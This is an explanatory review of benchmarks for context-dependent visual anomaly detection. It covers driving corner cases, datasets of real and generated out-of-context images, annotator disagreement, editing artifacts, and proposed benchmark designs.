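A car passes through most places too quickly to learn what is normal in each. In *Systematization of Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2020) sort the situations that a car's vision system may handle badly into five levels. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
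|---|---|---|
| Pixel | the image data | low sun dazzles the camera |
| Domain | the general appearance of the surroundings | snow, for a system trained in summer |
| Object | an object of an unknown kind | an okapi on the road |
| Scene | known objects in an unusual place or number | a runner on a highway, or a crowd filling a street |
| Scenario | a pattern that develops over time | a car ahead swerves across two lanes |

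Unknown objects are anomalies at the object level, while known objects in the wrong place are anomalies at the scene level. The woman crossing the road in Tempe and the pickup towed backwards in Phoenix both belong at the scene level or above, since pedestrians and pickups are familiar objects.

Public driving datasets, such as Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and StreetHazards, mostly cover object-level anomalies. CODA, a collection of 1,500 real driving scenes published in 2022, also labels its corner cases by object. None of the four has labels for familiar objects in the wrong place.

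Street Scene comes closest to filling this gap. It marks jaywalkers, cyclists outside their lane and cars outside theirs with a box around each, and all of these are known objects in unusual places on a road. But the camera is fixed and looks down on the street. Yang and Radke's detector depends on this fixed view because it learns the street's regions from about an hour of training video in which each pixel always shows the same spot.

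A car could get similar regions from a detailed map that marks lanes, crossings and pavements. A driving benchmark could then label each pedestrian or vehicle by whether it is somewhere the map and the traffic rules allow. The rules would need to vary by place, as they do in OpenDef-Bench, because crossing away from a crosswalk is illegal in some cities and routine in others. Even where it is routine, the car must respond to the pedestrian, so the benchmark would need separate labels for "unusual" and "dangerous".

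### Which tests are usable

MVTec LOCO AD is the most useful of these tests for measuring context on its own. Its annotators labelled logical and structural anomalies separately, and because a product has a fixed design, they could say exactly which rule an image breaks. Street Scene is also useful, but it covers only one street. Its fixed camera lets a detector learn where things belong, and its researchers wrote down what was normal before they chose the training videos.

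NWPU Campus covers far more places, but its scores can't show how well a detector handles scene-dependent events until those events are labelled separately. OpenDef-Bench states the rules for every video and is better for testing whether a model can follow them. The Odd-One-Out benchmarks suit inspection of many similar objects. These benchmarks and the two campus and street datasets require different outputs, so a ranking on one may not carry over to another. Röchner and colleagues warn that datasets from the same field can differ in what a detector must do.

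Traffic laws and detailed maps could serve as a written specification for driving. However, its main anomaly datasets lack labels that connect these laws and maps to the objects on the road.

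## Why are there so few public benchmarks for context-dependent anomalies?

Image generators can now make pictures of misplaced objects by the tens of thousands, but real photographs with checked labels are still scarce. Apart from MIT-OOC and CAAD-Real, the main source is a set of 309 anomalous photographs and screenshots that *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) collected from Reddit.

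| Collection | How the anomalies were made | Images with an anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| COCO-OOC | pasting | 106,036 |
| COinCO | inpainting | 64,879 with agreed labels |
| CAAD-Syn | generating the whole image | about 11,500 |
| Household scenes | inpainting | 10,527 |
| CAAD-Real | real photographs | 479 |
| CAVE | real photographs and screenshots | 309 |
| MIT-OOC | real photographs | 209 |

Edited and generated images outnumber the real ones by almost 200 to 1. The total of 997 real images overstates the number with context-dependent anomalies, because CAVE also includes anomalies such as contradictory text and odd colours. CAVE has only 52 normal images, so a false-alarm rate of 10% measured on it would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

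The best-supported explanation for the shortage is that it takes a lot of work to find real examples and agree on their labels. The huge number of possible combinations and the fact that companies keep their footage private probably explain less.

### Rare scenes

Mishra and colleagues exhaustively searched two free photography sites and found only 479 anomalous photographs. This is good evidence that such photographs are rare on those sites, but other sources may have more. Bhagwatkar and colleagues took their anomalous photographs from popular posts on four forums, including one about workplace hazards, where people share things that confuse or annoy them.

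In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured rarity more directly by counting which of COCO's 80 classes appear together in its 117,266 annotated training photographs. Some pairs, such as a toaster and a giraffe, never appear together. The team used the counts to choose unusual neighbours for the objects in their new benchmark, STRANGE-Bench, whose 5,523 generated scenes test whether models still recognise those objects.

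Most of the missing pairs reflect what people photograph rather than chance. If two unrelated classes each appear in 1% of the 117,266 photographs, they should appear together in about 12 of them (117,266 × 0.01 × 0.01). Gairola and colleagues calculate that 85% of the missing pairs should have appeared at least ten times by chance. With an expected count of ten, the probability of seeing none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

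Larger collections fill many of these gaps. Objects365 has about 14 times as many training photographs, and only 36.4% of the never-seen pairs used in STRANGE-Bench are also missing from it. In its validation photographs, Gairola and colleagues also found 4,258 objects that appear with unusual partners and without their usual ones.

But a rare pair is not always out of place. A suitcase beside a refrigerator is uncommon, yet it happens when somebody comes home from a holiday. People would therefore have to inspect the candidates. If one in 20 were a real anomaly, finding 1,000 would take 20,000 inspections, or about 330 hours at a minute each. Mishra and colleagues probably spent longer than that checking generated images, so rarity makes a photographic benchmark slow to build but probably not impossible.

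### Too many combinations

Pairing 80 kinds of object with 50 kinds of scene gives 4,000 combinations. Five positions, three sizes and four times of day would raise the total to 240,000. Even 30 photographs of each basic pair would make 120,000 photographs. Checking them at one to two minutes each would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours.

Deciding which pairs are odd takes much less work. Three people spending ten seconds on each of the 4,000 pairs would need about 33 hours in total. Vaska and Helus made 400 such decisions by hand, for 50 objects in eight kinds of indoor scene. These decisions won't be right for every photograph, since a bed in a street is odd unless it is outside a furniture shop, but they are enough to start a search.

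A benchmark also doesn't have to cover every pair. One photograph for each of 400 randomly chosen pairs would be enough to estimate average accuracy to within about 5 percentage points, although it would provide little information about any particular pair. The number of combinations therefore doesn't explain why there are so few benchmarks, only why none is complete.

### Disagreement about what belongs

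The first version of the COinCO paper, from June 2025, compares a vision-language model's context labels with human judgements, starting from 1,000 images. The comparison kept the 477 images in which people judged that the new object was present and agreed on whether it fitted. The model's label matched theirs on 370 of the 477, or 77.6%.

The figure of 477 out of 1,000 depends on how often the inpainting worked as well as how often people agreed about context, so it isn't simply a rate of human agreement. If people saw the intended object in 600 images, they agreed about context in about 80% of those, but if they saw it in 900, they agreed in only 53%.

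The 77.6% also covers only the images on which people agreed, which leaves out those they found hardest to judge. The figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If people had called three-quarters of the 477 objects out of context, a program that gave every object that label would have matched them 75% of the time.

A later version of *Common Inpainted Objects In N Out of Context* replaces these labels. Three vision-language models evaluate each object's location, size and compatibility with the other objects, and the dataset keeps a label only if all three agree. The models agreed on 73,929 of the 97,722 images. In a new sample of 1,000 of these, the labels matched human judgements 95.1% of the time.

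This is an improvement, but much of it may come from excluding the difficult quarter of the images. If labels for those had been right half the time, overall agreement would be about 84%. The models can also give the same label for different reasons. In 164 of the sampled images, all three labeled the object out of context but differed on at least one of the three criteria.

Annotators also disagreed in CAVE, where three people rated how severe and how surprising each anomaly was. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.62 for severity and lower for surprise. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had already excluded images where the presence of an anomaly was debatable, so the ratings can't show how often people disagree about whether something is wrong at all.

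Differences between cultures are harder to measure. Bhagwatkar and colleagues judged that only four of their 334 anomalies might reflect a Western point of view, and GPT-4o flagged all four. But the images came from Reddit, and the team had asked annotators to consider what most people would find anomalous. A collection from many countries could easily contain more.

Mishra and colleagues warn that a detector could raise false alarms in legitimate but unfamiliar settings, especially in places poorly represented in its training data. Their own detector flagged a tent on the roof of an off-road vehicle, though people commonly camp this way.

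The sets of photographs are small as well as few, partly because judges disagree about the photographs. Each photograph needs several judges, and dataset makers often discard the ones on which the judges disagree.

### No shared definition

The existing datasets define anomalies in ways that give the same label to obvious cases but different labels to many others. The labels below come from applying each definition literally to three invented photographs.

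| Collection | What counts as an anomaly | Zebra in a kitchen | Dog as big as a car in a park | Road sign that contradicts itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COinCO | an object with the wrong location, size or neighbours | yes | yes | no |
| CAAD | a plausible subject in an incompatible setting | yes | no | no |
| CAVE | anything realistic that breaks an expectation | yes | no | yes |
| STRANGE-Bench | objects that seldom or never appear together | yes | no | no |

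A team whose definition differs slightly from earlier ones has a reason to build a new benchmark, and its scores can't simply be combined with those from older benchmarks. Mishra and colleagues, for example, built CAAD partly because they considered COCO-OOC a test of physical implausibility rather than of meaning.

The variety of names also makes benchmarks seem scarcer than they are. In 2023, Vaska and Helus listed only one earlier set of images with contextual anomalies, although MIT-OOC had been online since 2011. Bhagwatkar and colleagues call CAVE the first benchmark of real-world visual anomalies. Someone searching for "contextual anomaly" could miss both Gairola and colleagues' study of "typicality bias" and *ContextShift* (2026), which introduces a controlled benchmark for "context dependence" in object detection.

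The lack of a definition is therefore a good explanation for why there is no standard benchmark, but a weaker one for why there are so few benchmarks, since it also encourages teams to make new ones.

### Private footage

Driving and security companies presumably record many of the scenes that researchers need. Waymo's recall reports describe some of them, but researchers can't test a detector on a written description.

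This is the least documented of the five causes. There seems to be no public estimate of how many unusual scenes companies hold or have labelled. Releasing the footage could help a great deal with benchmarks for roads and surveillance, but annotators would still have to find the anomalies and agree on them. It would do little for benchmarks of kitchens and offices, where photographs with checked labels are also scarce.

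### What generated images get wrong

Benchmark makers who use image generators don't have to search for photographs of anomalies, and they know which object was meant to be odd. But generated images have problems that real photographs don't.

The most serious problem with creating anomalies by editing photographs is that editing leaves traces. COinCO tested four existing forgery detectors, and even the weakest found the inpainted pixels with an AUROC of 84.9%. If a benchmark compares edited anomalies with untouched normal photographs, a detector can score well by finding the edit, even if it ignores the scene.

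In COinCO, contextual errors and signs of editing overlap so much that context can be used to find forgeries. The paper multiplied each forgery detector's scores by five wherever a vision-language model classified an object's size or location as wrong, and all the detectors improved. This is useful for forensics, but it also means that a model trained to find misplaced objects in such images could learn to detect signs of editing.

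Testing on real photographs doesn't always rule out the possibility that a model has learned to spot editing flaws. The team trained three small vision-language models, one each for location, size and compatibility with other objects, on inpainted images of both kinds. Average accuracy on 2,000 untouched COCO photographs rose from 63.1% before training to 87.2% after. The team concludes that the models learned about context rather than editing flaws. But the object fitted in every untouched photograph, so a model that had learned to reject badly drawn objects would also do well, and one that accepted everything would score 100%.

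The same models' results on inpainted images are more informative because both the objects that fit their context and those that don't are edited. Average accuracy on these images rose only from 66.2% to 73.7%.

Generators also draw familiar combinations more readily than unusual ones. COinCO reports that newer models such as FLUX and Qwen Image produced better-looking objects that suited the scene but were less able to add ones that didn't, so it used the older Stable Diffusion. If unusual objects come out worse than fitting ones, a detector can use drawing quality as a clue even when every image is edited.

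Automatic checks can then remove some of the hardest cases. The object detector that filters COinCO's images recognised only 68% of the objects that people considered successfully inpainted. Gairola and colleagues found that detectors do worse on objects with unusual neighbours, so this filter probably rejects misplaced objects more often than ordinary ones and keeps the misplaced objects that are easiest to recognise. STRANGE-Bench similarly excludes any scene in which another model couldn't find every intended object.

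### Do the results carry over to real photographs?

The main argument for using generated images is that findings made with them have held up elsewhere. CC-CLIP was trained only on generated images, half of them anomalous, and still reached an AUROC of 80.2% on CAAD-Real. The generator made both the normal and the anomalous images, so the presence of generator traces alone could not distinguish them.

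Mishra and colleagues also report that CAAD-Syn scores better than older collections on an automatic measure of closeness to natural images. This evidence is weak because the measure is based on how accurately a generator can reconstruct a picture, which tends to be easier for pictures that a generator made. MIT-OOC scored worse than the generated images even though it consists of real photographs.

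Gairola and colleagues have better evidence that flawed drawings don't explain their results. People looked at 100 simple scenes and 100 scenes of objects that never appear together in COCO's training photographs, and named everything they could identify. They found the main object in 98.3% of the simple scenes and 97.3% of the unusual ones. A standard version of DINOv3, an image model fine-tuned on COCO, fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. The final benchmark images should be at least as clear, because these tests used an early version with looser checks.

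The weakness also appears in real photographs. Gairola and colleagues compared COCO photographs in which an object appeared alongside typical or atypical objects, and the models they report for this comparison scored 5.4 to 11.0 points lower with atypical ones. The effect therefore has the same direction in real photographs, but its size differs, as does the size of the improvement from a fix.

XPaste, an existing method, pastes extra objects into training images at random. The fix, a new method called Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS), is more likely to paste objects that rarely appear with the main one. It also adds 7,805 generated training scenes and averages the resulting model with the earlier one. The table gives DINOv3's gap in F1 between typical and atypical scenes.

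| Training | Gap on generated scenes | Gap on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.2 points | 5.5 points |
| XPaste | −0.7 points | 4.1 points |
| XPaste with AAS | −0.8 points | 3.9 points |

The training improves results by 23.0 points on generated scenes, where the problem seems to be solved, but it closes only 1.6 points of the gap on real photographs, leaving most of it. Nearly all of the improvement comes from ordinary pasting. Averaged over four training runs, the gap on real photographs with AAS is 4.1 points, the same as the table's figure for XPaste alone.

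Part of the difference is expected, because the generated scenes include combinations far stranger than any in the real test. The extra training scenes also came from the same generator as the benchmark, which may have contributed to the difference. Gairola and colleagues redrew some test scenes with a second generator and found that AAS still helped, though the second generator was a smaller model from the same family.

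Generated images are therefore good for finding a weakness and comparing its causes under controlled conditions, but they are much less reliable for estimating how often a system will fail on real photographs or judging whether a fix has worked.

### Better designs

A benchmark could show the same object in two contexts, one normal and one anomalous, and give credit only when a detector classifies both images correctly. A detector that uses only the object will give both images the same label, so it will get exactly one of them right. Its accuracy on individual images will be 50%, but it will get none of the pairs right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

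The same approach works for arrangement. Gairola and colleagues propose generating two matched images of the same objects, one with the objects in their usual positions and one with a position that breaks the pattern. They tried to measure the effect of arrangement without matched images, but the results were inconclusive, partly because strongly associated objects also tend to have more fixed arrangements, so the effects of association and arrangement are hard to separate.

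Edited images need edited controls of both kinds, some with objects that fit and others with objects that don't. A full design has four groups:

| | Object fits | Object doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | ordinary photographs | real anomalies |
| Edited photograph | inpainted fitting objects | inpainted misplaced objects |

A detector that responds only to editing would separate the top left group from the bottom right almost perfectly. Within the bottom row, it would do no better than chance if the generator drew both kinds of object equally well. People should check whether it did, as Gairola and colleagues did when they had raters audit 330 scenes and found an average difference of 2.2 points between typical and atypical ones. COinCO already has 9,050 inpainted objects that the three models agreed were in context, which could be used in the bottom row.

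The top right group is the hardest to fill, but researchers could stage some of it. They could photograph a toaster in a bathroom in a few minutes, with no editing traces, and then easily photograph the same toaster in a kitchen. They can't safely stage runners on highways. A photographer may also frame a deliberately odd scene differently from an ordinary one, so the same person should take both photographs in the same way.

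A benchmark should also test detectors in several contexts they were not trained on. Wilkinghoff and colleagues criticise existing tests of changing conditions because they typically train a detector in one set of conditions and test it in one other. A detector can pass such a test just because the second set is easy. With 50 kinds of scene, researchers could train on 40 and test on the other ten, then repeat with different groups of ten. They should report the worst results as well as the average, because an average AUROC of 86% could mean 86% in every kind of scene, or 90% in nine kinds and 50% in the tenth.

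Labels should record how much people disagree. Suppose 60% of people would call a scene odd. A panel of five would reach a majority for "odd" 68% of the time, so almost a third of panels would give the opposite label. If 90% of people would call it odd, fewer than 1% of panels would. A single yes-or-no label does not show this difference. CAVE includes the three individual ratings of severity, surprise and difficulty for each anomaly, and a benchmark could do the same for whether anything is wrong. It should also record where the judges live, and could keep separate labels for location, size and neighbouring objects so that users can apply their own definition of an anomaly.

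Wilkinghoff and colleagues set out three broader requirements for evaluation: it should test whether a detector identifies anomalies relative to the context it has inferred, whether it generalises across conditions, and whether it remains reliable when evidence about the context is missing or corrupted. They also want evaluation to separate these abilities from general robustness to changes in the data, since a detector may work well in poor lighting but still miss an object that doesn't belong in a room.

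Meeting these requirements means storing some of the context outside the picture, such as the hour in their museum example. A benchmark could pair the same photograph of a visitor in the gallery with a daytime hour and a night-time hour, so that the correct answers are opposite. It could also withhold the hour, or pair a night-time hour with a photograph of a crowded gallery. In these cases, a good detector would report that the context was uncertain.
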